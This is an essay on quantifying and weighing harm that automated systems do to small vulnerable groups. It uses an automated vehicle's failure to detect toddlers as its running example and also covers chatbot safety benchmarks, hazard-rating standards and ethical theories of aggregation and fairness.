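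Suppose that a failure does ten times as much harm to a toddler, on average, as to anyone else. For example, a failure might be five times as likely to end in a collision, because toddlers rarely jump out of the way, and the injuries might be twice as bad. One unit of harm is the average harm from a failure involving someone who isn't a toddler.

| Threshold | Toddler failures | Harm to toddlers | Harm to everyone else | Total harm |
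|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 110 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 90 cm | 502 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 cm | 895 | 8,900 | 1,000 | 9,900 |

The factor of ten is an estimate of physical consequences. Anyone who thinks harm to the worse off deserves extra moral weight should apply that weight separately, so that readers can tell the prediction from the value judgment.

The formula also gives the effect of a small rise in the threshold t, where the last factor is the jump in the failure rate:

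extra failures per centimeter = N × f(t) × (0.2 − 0.001)

Near 90 cm, each centimeter of height includes about 5% of toddlers, so there are 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.199, or about 50, failures a year. That is 500 units of harm, half the harm the vehicle does to all other pedestrians combined.

### Where the inputs come from

Analysts can estimate exposure from trip records, sensor data or population statistics, but these often omit the trait that defines the vulnerable group. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), a paper on rating hazards in cars, describes predicting exposure accurately as one of the harder parts of the rating process.

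Severity estimates can come from injury records or expert judgment. The formula needs numbers proportional to harm, and a rating of 4 on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm of a 2. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In the paper's own test of mental-health advice, experts converted four levels of clinical urgency into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the step from the third level to the fourth counts six times as much as the step from the first to the second.

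For bad advice, severity is often the least certain input, because nobody records what the user did next. For a physical system whose failure threshold falls within a small group, the failure probability is usually less certain than the severity. If tests put the vehicle's threshold at 80 cm with a standard error of 8 cm, the 95% interval runs from about 64 to 96 cm, and toddler failures could range from about 6 to 760 a year, a factor of more than 100. Few analysts would be that unsure about the number of toddlers or the harm from hitting one.

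### What an uncertain threshold does to the estimate

The number of failures at the best estimate of the threshold can understate expected harm, because errors in the two directions don't cancel out. A threshold of exactly 80 cm, the best estimate, would cause 110 failures. If the true threshold is 72 cm, there are 17 failures, 93 fewer. If it is 88 cm, there are 404, which is 294 more. The bell curve of heights rises toward 90 cm, so raising the threshold by 8 cm adds many more toddlers than lowering it by 8 cm removes.

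If errors in the threshold also follow a bell curve, the average has a simple formula. With a best estimate t and a standard error s, the expected share of toddlers below the threshold is:

Φ((t − 90) / √(8² + s²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For a best estimate of 80 cm and a standard error of 8 cm, the share is 18.8% instead of 10.6%, which raises the expected number of failures from 110 to about 192.

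| Best estimate | Failures if the estimate is exact | Expected failures with a standard error of 8 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 110 | 192 |
| 90 cm | 502 | 502 |
| 100 cm | 895 | 813 |

When the best estimate of the threshold is 100 cm, the correction reverses. Most toddlers are already below that height, so a higher threshold would endanger few more, while a lower one would spare many. The correction is zero when the best estimate equals the group's median height. Uncertainty about a threshold therefore raises expected harm when most of the group would be safe at the best estimate, and lowers it somewhat when most of the group would be in danger.

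More tests shrink the correction. If they reduced the standard error to 2 cm and the best estimate stayed at 80 cm, the expected number of failures would fall to 117. The tests might also change the best estimate.

Exposure and severity don't need this kind of correction, because doubling either doubles the harm. If they are independent of the other inputs, the analyst can use their averages.

### Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway

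Without the automated vehicle, people would drive instead, and they also hit pedestrians. The harm the system adds is its expected harm minus the expected harm from the alternative. Suppose human drivers fail in 1% of encounters with toddlers, whatever their height, and in 0.2% of encounters with everyone else. The table compares human drivers with a vehicle whose threshold is exactly 80 cm.

| Group | Failures, human drivers | Failures, vehicle | Harm, human drivers | Harm, vehicle |
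|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 50 | 110 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Everyone else | 1,990 | 995 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,040 | 1,105 | 2,500 | 2,100 |

The vehicle nearly halves the number of failures and reduces total harm by about a sixth, but it more than doubles the harm to toddlers. An analyst who compared only the totals would miss this increase. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which automated driving halves total road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. If pedestrians had made up 15% of deaths before, they would make up 60% afterward.

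The same problem can recur within the group. With a threshold of 70 cm, the vehicle would fail with about 11 toddlers a year, compared with 50 for human drivers, so toddlers as a whole would be safer. But about 31 encounters a year involve toddlers under 70 cm, and the vehicle would fail in six of them, compared with 0.3 for human drivers.

The alternative also has to be one the group would really have. If a chatbot gives poor medical answers in Zulu, the alternative might be a nurse in one town and nobody in the next. The same answers could then increase harm overall in the first town and reduce it in the second.

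### From benchmark scores to harm in use

Most benchmarks supply only one of the formula's inputs, the failure rate. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 79% of benchmarks relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates. The paper proposes multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real queries. The table applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The failure rates come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

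| Kind of request | Not refused | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

The failure rates for sexual and violent content are similar, but failures with sexual content are almost ten times as common in use. Self-harm failures are so rare in use that one would have to be about 1,000 times as severe as a failure with sexual content for the two categories to do equal total harm. That is quite possible, since a bad answer about self-harm can contribute to a death, while many adults who ask for sexual content come to no harm from it. Without severity, the conversion could lead a company to neglect the small group that a failure hurts most. Yu and colleagues add severity as a further factor for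 this reason.

The multiplication also assumes that real requests of each kind are about as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark. WildChat's users may not be typical, so the frequencies are better for comparing orders of magnitude than for predicting exact numbers.

The paper goes further in an example about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. It multiplies an estimated 5.4 million such teens by an assumed frequency of chatbot use, each product's reach, and the share of teens with a given problem. It then weights the answers by the severity of the situation and by how far they fall short of good practice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, but the estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high.

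ChatGPT's estimated total harm is higher than Claude's only because ChatGPT is more widely used. The paper puts ChatGPT's market share at 59% and Claude's at 3%, which gives ChatGPT about 20 times as many of these conversations. ChatGPT's estimated harm per conversation was roughly a third lower. The totals better show where an improvement would help the most teenagers, but harm per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing between the two products. Both estimates are rough, partly because the share of teens with a problem is a weak proxy for the share of conversations about it. A teen in crisis may talk to a chatbot far more often than others do.

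When severity varies widely, a typical case can be much less severe than the average. Yu and colleagues estimate that a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users would owe about $10,000 a year for copyright infringement. They assume damages of $31,591 per case, the midpoint of past court awards on a logarithmic scale. The average award is much higher because a few awards run into the millions. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with the spread the paper reports, the average is about $400,000, and the expected cost is about 13 times their estimate. Similarly, if a few deaths accounted for most of the harm to the toddlers, an estimate based on a typical injury would leave out most of that harm.

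### Conclusions that survive uncertain inputs

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply a similar formula to criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the result for a world without AI. Their central estimate is that public access to one of the most capable models would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

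The estimate of added harm depends on an estimate of current cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure scales with it, so the added harm could be from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The researchers therefore make a strong claim only where the whole interval supports it. The estimated harm from public access exceeds their reference level of $1 billion throughout the interval. They make no such claim about access restricted to vetted customers, where the estimated harm comes within a factor of two of the reference level near the top of the interval.

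The model leaves out the use of AI for defense, which probably works best against common attacks such as phishing. Even if defenders canceled out all the added harm from those attacks, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

This is a sensible way to report a rough estimate, but the interval reflects uncertainty in only one input. The researchers chose most of the others themselves, including how much AI helps attackers. At the low end of the damage estimate, the added harm would fall below $1 billion only if those choices overstated it by a factor of about 14. That margin is wide, but nobody has measured how wide it needs to be. For biological weapons, the evidence was so thin that the researchers gave no number.

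Anterola and colleagues put off a fuller treatment using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws every input at random from its plausible range, computes the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. For the vehicle, with the threshold at 80 cm give or take 8 cm and the other inputs fixed, this would give an average of about 2,900 units of harm, compared with 2,500 for human drivers, and a one-in-twenty chance of more than 7,500. The vehicle probably does less harm than human drivers, because that is true if its threshold is below 81.5 cm, which has a 58% chance. Its expected harm is still higher than theirs because the harm would be so large if the threshold were high. Since the comparison depends on where the threshold falls, a company in this position needs more tests with toddlers around 80 cm tall.

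### Exposure that changes after release

An estimate made before release can become wrong even if the system stays the same. If the company starts serving routes near nurseries and toddlers rise from 0.5% to 2% of encounters, the vehicle with an 80 cm threshold will fail with 440 of them a year instead of 110. Total harm will rise from 2,100 to about 5,400 units, while the overall success rate slips only from 99.89% to 99.86%. (Cruise's decision to run fewer cars by day changed exposure in the other direction.)

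The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep running into situations they aren't prepared to handle. Data from the first city may not reliably predict how the cars will perform in the fifteenth.

Exposure also depends on how the system behaves, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. A car that avoids traffic by taking residential streets will meet more children than one that stays on main roads. For the same reason, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that traffic data from human drivers may not fit automated vehicles, and recommends collecting data continuously.

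Moving a technology to a new product can change several inputs to a harm estimate at once. In a 2020 analysis, the Federal Transit Administration, the US public transport agency, considered putting automated driving features from cars and trucks into city buses. Buses encounter more pedestrians, and they carry standing passengers without seat belts. A hard stop that saves a child in the road could throw an elderly passenger to the floor, so an analyst can't simply copy the severity figures from cars.

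### When every copy has the same weakness

Human drivers have different weaknesses, so a child whom one driver overlooks will probably be safe with the next, but copies of the same vehicle share a threshold. If a toddler under 80 cm meets these vehicles 20 times in a year, with an independent 20% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure is 99%. If every toddler faced the average rate of 2.2% instead, that chance would be 36%. The expected number of failures across all toddlers is the same in both cases, but with a threshold the same few children bear the risk each time.

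Copies of an AI system can also fail at the same moment. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites traffic police in Wuhan, China, who said more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the evening of March 31. Some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. On July 4, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Neither failure depended on a passenger's or pedestrian's traits, but a bad software update could change the failure threshold of every car in a fleet just as suddenly.

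Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an update raises the vehicle's threshold from 80 to 100 cm for a month before anyone notices. The expected number of toddler failures rises only from 110 to about 117 a year, but the bad month would have about 75 failures instead of the usual nine. The yearly average is correct, but a company that plans only for it will be unprepared for that month.

Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year. A hundred cars that stop at once may block every route an ambulance could take, while a hundred separate breakdowns would mostly be a nuisance. When failures compound like this, assigning each one a fixed severity understates the total harm.

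### Ratings that discount rare hazards

Many safety engineers use ratings instead of explicit calculations. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the ISO 26262 rating depends on the sum of three class numbers, for severity, controllability and exposure. Severity and controllability go up to 3, and exposure runs from 0 ("almost never") to 4 ("very frequently"). For an uncontrollable and possibly fatal hazard, the rating therefore drops one level with each step down in exposure, from D at class 4 to A at class 1. If the sum is 6 or less, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

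Rare hazards should be discounted somewhat, since the expected harm formula also multiplies by exposure, but the classes are crude. The rating table in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives a B to an uncontrollable hazard in the most frequent situations, even if it causes only the mildest class of injury. An uncontrollable hazard that is fatal gets the same rating if its exposure is two classes lower. If each exposure class represents a tenfold change, this treats one death as equal to about 100 of the mildest injuries.

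More seriously, the rating can depend on how the analyst divides up the situations. "The car fails to brake for a pedestrian" is a frequent situation and would get a high rating. "The car fails to brake for a toddler," "for a wheelchair user" and "for a person crouching" are each rare, and each would get a lower one. Total expected harm stays the same however the situations are divided, because it is the sum of the expected harm in each. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which favors explicit calculation, notes that adding more factors to the definition of a scenario can lower its exposure. ISO 26262 offers some protection because it gives a hazard the rating of its worst situation, but this helps toddlers only if the analyst keeps them under the general hazard.

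In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for NHTSA, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the radar may stop detecting that car, and the system may then fail to slow down in time. The hazard is in the highest severity class, but its low scores for exposure and controllability reduce its rating to ordinary quality management, at least in this situation. She questions the evidence for the low controllability score and says people are bad at guessing how often rare events happen. In her view, the most conservative approach when valid data are missing is to rate the hazard by severity alone.

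That rule would protect small groups from guesswork, but on its own it can't rank hazards that are equally severe. Some in the industry also object to the cost. A workable compromise is to base the rating on severity and lower it only when the company has measured the affected group's exposure.

Even with a perfect exposure score, the analysis could miss some hazards. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers these ratings, addresses malfunctions and excludes a system's normal performance. A detector that works as designed but can't recognize a person under 80 cm tall has not malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limits, so an analyst who rates only malfunctions could overlook the risk to toddlers.

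## Weighing harm to a few against benefit to many

After estimating the harm to each group, a company still has to decide whether a benefit to most people justifies more harm to a few. Suppose an update to the vehicle in the running example halves failures with other pedestrians but raises the toddler threshold from 80 to 90 cm.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with toddlers | 110 | 502 |
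| Failures with everyone else | 995 | 495 |
| All failures | 1,105 | 997 |
| Failure rate with toddlers | 2.2% | 10% |
| Failure rate with everyone else | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The loss falls entirely on toddlers between 80 and 90 cm tall. They account for about 1,970 encounters a year, and the failure rate in those encounters rises from 0.1% to 20%. The rate stays at 20% for shorter toddlers and at 0.1% for taller ones.

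### Adding up the harm

The simplest rule is to choose the version with the least total expected harm. This rule is appealing because it counts everyone equally, so preventing 500 failures is better than preventing 392 equally bad ones. The economist John Harsanyi also argued from self-interest that people who were equally likely to be anyone affected would want the best average outcome. Someone equally likely to be any of the pedestrians in the million encounters would have a 0.111% chance of suffering a failure before the update and a 0.100% chance after it.

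If every failure does the same harm, this rule narrowly favors the update. The update prevents 500 failures and causes 392, so it increases total harm if the average failure hurts a toddler more than 1.27 times as much as it hurts anyone else. At the factor of ten used earlier, total harm rises from 2,100 to 5,500 units. Even if the update eliminated every failure with other pedestrians, it would then do more harm than good. A company that counts severity can therefore reject this update without giving toddlers special moral weight.

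The rule protects a group less as the group gets smaller. In a town where toddlers make up one in 2,000 encounters instead of one in 200, the update would add about 390 units of harm to toddlers and remove about 500 from everyone else. Total harm would fall, though a toddler of any given height would face the same increase in risk as in the first town, and the toddlers who got hurt would receive nothing in return. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding gains and losses across people treats them like a single person, who can sensibly accept a loss for a larger gain.

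### Extra weight for the worse off

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, described the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In mathematical terms, the analyst adds up a function of each person's well-being that flattens as well-being rises:

moral value = Σ g(w)

Here w is a person's well-being over a lifetime, and g could be the square root. If well-being runs from 0 to 100, falling from 100 to 95 then lowers moral value by about 0.25, while falling from 100 to 0 lowers it by 10. The second loss is 20 times as large but counts about 40 times as much. Unlike a concern for equality, the priority view gives no reason to make the vehicle worse for adults just to close the gap with toddlers.

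If all failures did equal harm, any moral weight on toddlers above 1.27 would be enough to reject the update. But there is no agreed way to set the weight, and under any fixed weight, a benefit to a large group can still outweigh harm to a small enough one. The priority view also has odd implications when only one person is involved. Suppose a doctor can give a patient a well-being of 49 for certain, or an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble is slightly better for the patient on average, at 50, but with the square root the certain option scores 7 and the gamble 5. The priority view therefore favors the certain option, though it is hard to see why the doctor should choose what is worse for the patient when nobody else is affected.

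Severity, a prediction of what a failure does to someone, is easy to confuse with priority, a judgment about how much that harm matters morally. The factor of ten for toddlers is a severity estimate that already allows for their fragility, so an analyst who doubled it to 20 because toddlers are fragile would count that fragility twice. In the town with few toddlers, that mistake would change the decision, because the estimated added harm to toddlers would rise from 390 units to about 780, more than the 500 that the update removes.

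One way to tell the two apart is to imagine two people who suffer exactly the same loss. A reason to give one of them more weight even then, such as a life that was already going badly, belongs under priority. (Safety margins, such as the tenfold factors that toxicologists use, are different again, because they allow for ignorance of the facts.)

### Putting the worst-served group first

Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are justified only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Unlike Harsanyi, he thought they would have no basis for estimating their odds of holding each position, and so would protect themselves against the worst one. Rawls meant this principle for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a software update is only an analogy.

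Machine learning has a similar technique called worst-group training. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples. Worst-group training repeatedly measures each group's error and gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, which pushes the system to improve on them. Developers need to know which group each example belongs to, at least for part of the data. They also have to keep the system from memorizing its training examples, because it would then make no training errors on any group, and there would be no error left for the weighting to correct.

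If toddlers are one of the groups, this rule blocks the update, because the worst group's failure rate rises from 2.2% to 10%. But if the company groups pedestrians by height, the worst group is toddlers under 80 cm, whose failure rate is 20% with or without the update, so the two versions tie. A common solution is to break ties by comparing the next-worst group, here toddlers between 80 and 90 cm, and this again blocks the update. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results.

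Following the rule can also leave in place much more harm to everyone else than it prevents among toddlers. Suppose a different update eliminated all 995 failures with other pedestrians but raised the threshold from 80 to 81 cm, adding about 25 failures with toddlers. The company would have to reject it. Even if each toddler failure counts as ten units of harm, rejecting the update means accepting 995 units to avoid about 250.

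### Averaging over the worst cases

One compromise is conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of trading days. For the vehicle, an analyst can rank all encounters by their risk of failure and average the risk across the highest-ranked ones.

| Encounters included | Average failure rate before | Average failure rate after |
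|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 0.05% | 20% | 20% |
| Riskiest 0.1% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Riskiest 0.5% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Riskiest 5% | 0.31% | 1.05% |
| All | 0.111% | 0.100% |

The rule resembles putting the worst-served group first when the share is very small, and becomes the ordinary average when the share includes all encounters. The analyst must choose the share, which is a weakness, but the choice hardly matters here because the update looks worse at any share from just above 0.05% to about 79%. The analyst also doesn't need to define groups in advance, only to estimate the risk of each encounter. That is difficult for the riskiest encounters because they are the rarest in the data.

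The same calculation can account for uncertainty about the threshold. If the current vehicle's threshold is estimated at 80 cm with a standard error of 8 cm, its expected harm is about 2,900 units a year, but the average over the worst 5% of possibilities is about 8,800. A cautious company might compare updates using the second figure.

### When small benefits don't add up

Suppose an update also saved each passenger one minute per trip. Over 42 million trips, that comes to 80 years, about as long as a toddler can expect to live. If a minute saved were worth as much as a minute of life, adding up the benefits could justify a toddler's death in exchange for slightly faster trips.

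Many people think that no number of such small benefits could justify a death, but they still accept adding up benefits in some cases. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that it is better to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than to save one from death, but better to save one person from death than any number from a very minor harm. Mann (2026) gives mild headaches as an example of a harm too minor to count against a premature death.

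Voorhoeve's rule, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out step by step, works as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side.
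5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

The third step already favors the worse off, so multiplying the result by a priority weight would count that consideration twice.

A European Commission expert group similarly concluded that less congestion or a cleaner environment should not count as compensation for more physical harm to road users (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*).

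The toddler update is harder to judge because it offers other pedestrians safety, not just convenience. The company could compare changes in risk. Each toddler between 80 and 90 cm faces an extra 19.9 percentage points of risk per encounter, while each other pedestrian's risk falls by 0.05 points, so the toddler's claim is about 400 times as strong. If the other pedestrians' claims are too weak to count, the company should reject the update however many people benefit. The company could instead compare actual injuries. Some of the 500 failures that the update prevents would have killed someone, and those people's claims are as strong as those of the toddlers who would die. The company would then have to add up the deaths on each side.

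Neither comparison is entirely satisfactory. Comparing injuries would make it hard to justify driving for pleasure, because enough pleasure trips will eventually kill someone. Comparing risks avoids this problem because each person's risk is tiny, but it can also allow many deaths if the company spreads the risk thinly over enough people. The same choice between comparing risks and comparing injuries arises in T. M. Scanlon's theory of ethics, which tests a principle by comparing individuals' complaints against it.

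Limited aggregation also has a problem with consistency. Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against the philosopher Patrick Tomlin's argument that it breaks plausible rules of logic. An invented example shows one kind of inconsistency. A rescuer who can either save one person's leg or prevent 1,000 broken wrists chooses to prevent the broken wrists. In a separate case, she can save either one life, or one life and a hand, and she chooses the life and the hand. If the two cases are combined, she can either save a life and a leg, or save a life and a hand and prevent 1,000 broken wrists. With a life at stake on each side, the broken wrists are too minor to count. The leg outweighs the hand, so she chooses the life and the leg, which are the options she rejected when the cases were separate.

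In reply to a dilemma posed by the philosopher Joe Horton, Hart argues that views of this kind can't avoid such reversals but are defensible despite them. That seems right for a rare emergency. But a company that releases many updates has a practical problem, because its decision could depend on whether it assesses two changes separately or together.

### Whether age should count

Health economists often measure harm in quality-adjusted life years, calculated by multiplying the years a person loses by a score for their health in those years. A toddler with 80 years left loses twice as much by dying as an adult with 40, if both would have been in good health. If failures were equally likely to kill in both groups, that ratio of 2 would be enough to reject the update, since it exceeds 1.27.

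However, economists usually discount future years. At 3.5% a year, a rate common in British health economics, 80 years count as 26.7 years and 40 count as 21.4. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the update narrowly passes. At 1.5%, the ratio is 1.55, and the update fails again. Because the result is so sensitive to the discount rate, the decision should be based on better evidence about injuries instead.

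Life years lost should be counted as part of a harm's severity. Adding a moral weight for age is a separate step. One argument for it is that everyone deserves a "fair innings", or a normal span of life, which a child who dies at two has missed. This argument also rests on the years lost, so adding the weight to a count of life years risks counting the same loss twice. Moral weights for age also don't always favor toddlers. Early versions of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international estimate of ill health, valued a year of young adulthood more than a year of early childhood, though the researchers later dropped these weights.

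The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Sparing the young over the old was one of the strongest preferences, though it was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The respondents were volunteers, and the questions involved deaths that were certain, so the results are weak evidence of how people would distribute small risks. Even a widely shared preference for sparing the young may not be fair.

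Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took the opposite view, strictly prohibiting distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, applied the ban to a choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, citing human dignity.

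The prohibition concerns whom to hit in a crash, so a car may still drive more carefully past a toddler than past an adult. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars could slow down and leave more space around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. They say this would correct an inequality in safety without placing a higher value on the safety of the people it protects. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman similarly argues that, in Waymo's Santa Monica collision, the presence of children at school drop-off time called for extra caution. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted cars to treat all road users equally, and another wanted them to adjust their driving to protect vulnerable ones. These views are compatible if equal treatment means protecting everyone equally.

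Unlike most traits, age also changes for everyone, and each person passes through every stage. If the update stayed in use for a lifetime, the average person would suffer fewer failures in total, despite a riskier early childhood. This is a reason to judge an age threshold somewhat less harshly than one that affects wheelchair users, many of whom would face the extra risk for life. But today's adults would benefit without having faced the extra risk as children, and a child killed at two would not live to benefit from the lower risk at later ages.

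### Moving risk onto vulnerable people

Several proposals for regulating automated vehicles reject judging safety by total harm alone. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that automated vehicles must do less harm than human drivers, but that this is not enough to make them acceptably safe. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. One of their criteria for acceptable safety is that the technology must not, on balance, shift risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups.

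Much of their argument is a prediction that the public won't accept such a shift. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly doubts that anyone would tolerate a dramatic increase in schoolchildren's deaths just because total deaths had fallen. These predictions are plausible, but the public's response wouldn't establish whether the shift is fair.

Koopman and Widen's legal argument is stronger. Courts don't excuse a negligent killing because the driver has saved lives on other occasions, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer driver differently. If the company has measured the new threshold and releases the update anyway, it can't claim that the extra failures with toddlers were unforeseeable.

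They also warn that a beneficial change can hide a harmful one. In their example, automatic emergency braking makes a car safer and its automated driving makes it more dangerous, but the car is still safer overall than the average car on the road. The toddler update may also combine a beneficial change with a harmful one. Before weighing its benefits against its harms, the company should ask whether engineers can keep the improvement for other pedestrians and leave the threshold at 80 cm. That version would have about 605 failures a year, fewer than either of the other versions.

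Bonnefon and colleagues propose testing every new model or update to check that no category of road user is at greater risk of harm than with conventional driving. In the running example, human drivers fail in 50 encounters with toddlers a year. The vehicle fails in 110 even before the update, so it does not pass the test. But the categories they give as examples are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. If the category is all pedestrians, human drivers fail 2,040 times a year, and both versions of the vehicle pass easily. The test protects toddlers only if the regulator treats them as a separate category.

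The German commission set a different condition. It held that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission reasoned, much as Harsanyi did, that such programming is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be, just as a vaccination program is, even though it harms a few people. The update doesn't meet this condition, because toddlers between 80 and 90 cm tall are worse off from the start.

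The British government's draft principles are looser. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" but doesn't define "disproportionate". A company might therefore argue that 392 extra failures are proportionate to a benefit of 500. According to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, the consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027.

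A ban on all shifts of risk would make the decision depend on which version came first. Suppose the company had already released the update and wanted to undo it. Undoing it would prevent 392 failures with toddlers but add 500 with other pedestrians, so the ban would block the reversal too. Koopman and Widen's criterion avoids this problem because it covers only shifts onto vulnerable groups. It would stop the company from releasing the update but not from withdrawing it.

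### The cost of delay

Strict conditions can lead to more deaths if they keep a safer technology off the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for the United States. In the first, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve to 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. RAND found no scenario in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long term.

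These results depend on the model's assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are in use. Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers, said that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. She said the best policy probably lies between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and says that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.) The comparison also covers only total deaths, so it can't settle how much extra risk a small group should bear. Koopman and Widen add that early release exposes today's road users to danger partly for the benefit of future ones.

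The case for deploying automated cars quickly has grown stronger since 2017 because they now have a safety record. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, cites Waymo's figures showing that, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians than human drivers on the same roads. With differences that large, keeping such cars off the road would cause many avoidable injuries.

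Even so, a 93% reduction doesn't guarantee that every group is safer. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians, one of them a toddler. Automated cars would injure seven pedestrians in the same amount of driving, but in the extreme case all seven could be toddlers, seven times as many as before. Nothing suggests that this is true of Waymo, but only separate figures for small children could rule it out.

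Each month without the toddler update means about 42 more failures with other pedestrians and 33 fewer with toddlers. If all failures did equal harm, waiting would do as much net harm as nine failures a month. If a toddler failure does ten units of harm and any other failure does one, each month of waiting prevents about 285 units of harm on balance. So the company should wait for a version that doesn't change the toddler threshold. RAND's argument is much more persuasive against waiting for a perfect car than against fixing a known fault first.

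### Consent and who gains

Whether a risk is fair also depends on who chose it and who benefits from it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. He asks whether the people exposed also benefit, whether they have the relevant information and a say in the decision, and whether the decision-maker gains from risks that others bear.

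The update does badly on all of these questions. It benefits other pedestrians, and the company if fewer failures mean fewer claims. Toddlers gain only indirectly, when the vehicle spares a parent or an older sibling. They can't consent, and their parents can't realistically keep them away from every street the vehicle uses. The parents may not know the vehicle has a height threshold.

Medical AI can be easier to justify when the patient who runs the risk also gets the benefit. If a hospital has no pediatric radiologist at night, a program that misses some abnormalities in infants may still be better for them than no reading. Parents can weigh the risk against the benefit if the hospital tells them the error rate for infants. The same program would be harder to justify if the hospital used it to speed up care for adults and this made readings worse for infants.

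Finally, it matters whether the group was already worse off. In the running example, human drivers fail with toddlers five times as often as with other pedestrians. The vehicle fails with toddlers about 22 times as often before the update and about 200 times as often after it. Bonnefon and colleagues want automated vehicles to reduce such inequalities, and this update would make one much worse. If the vehicle had been safer for toddlers than for anyone else, a small rise in their risk could have spread risk more equally, and the case against the update would have rested on severity and the lack of consent.

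## Safety margins, restricted use and repair

A company that rejects the update still has a vehicle that fails with 110 toddlers a year, more than twice as many as human drivers do. The company can reduce the number of encounters with toddlers, make failures rarer, or make each failure less harmful.

| Response | What changes | Toddler failures | Harm to toddlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 110 | 1,100 |
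| Avoid nurseries and playgrounds, halving encounters with toddlers | Exposure | 55 | 550 |
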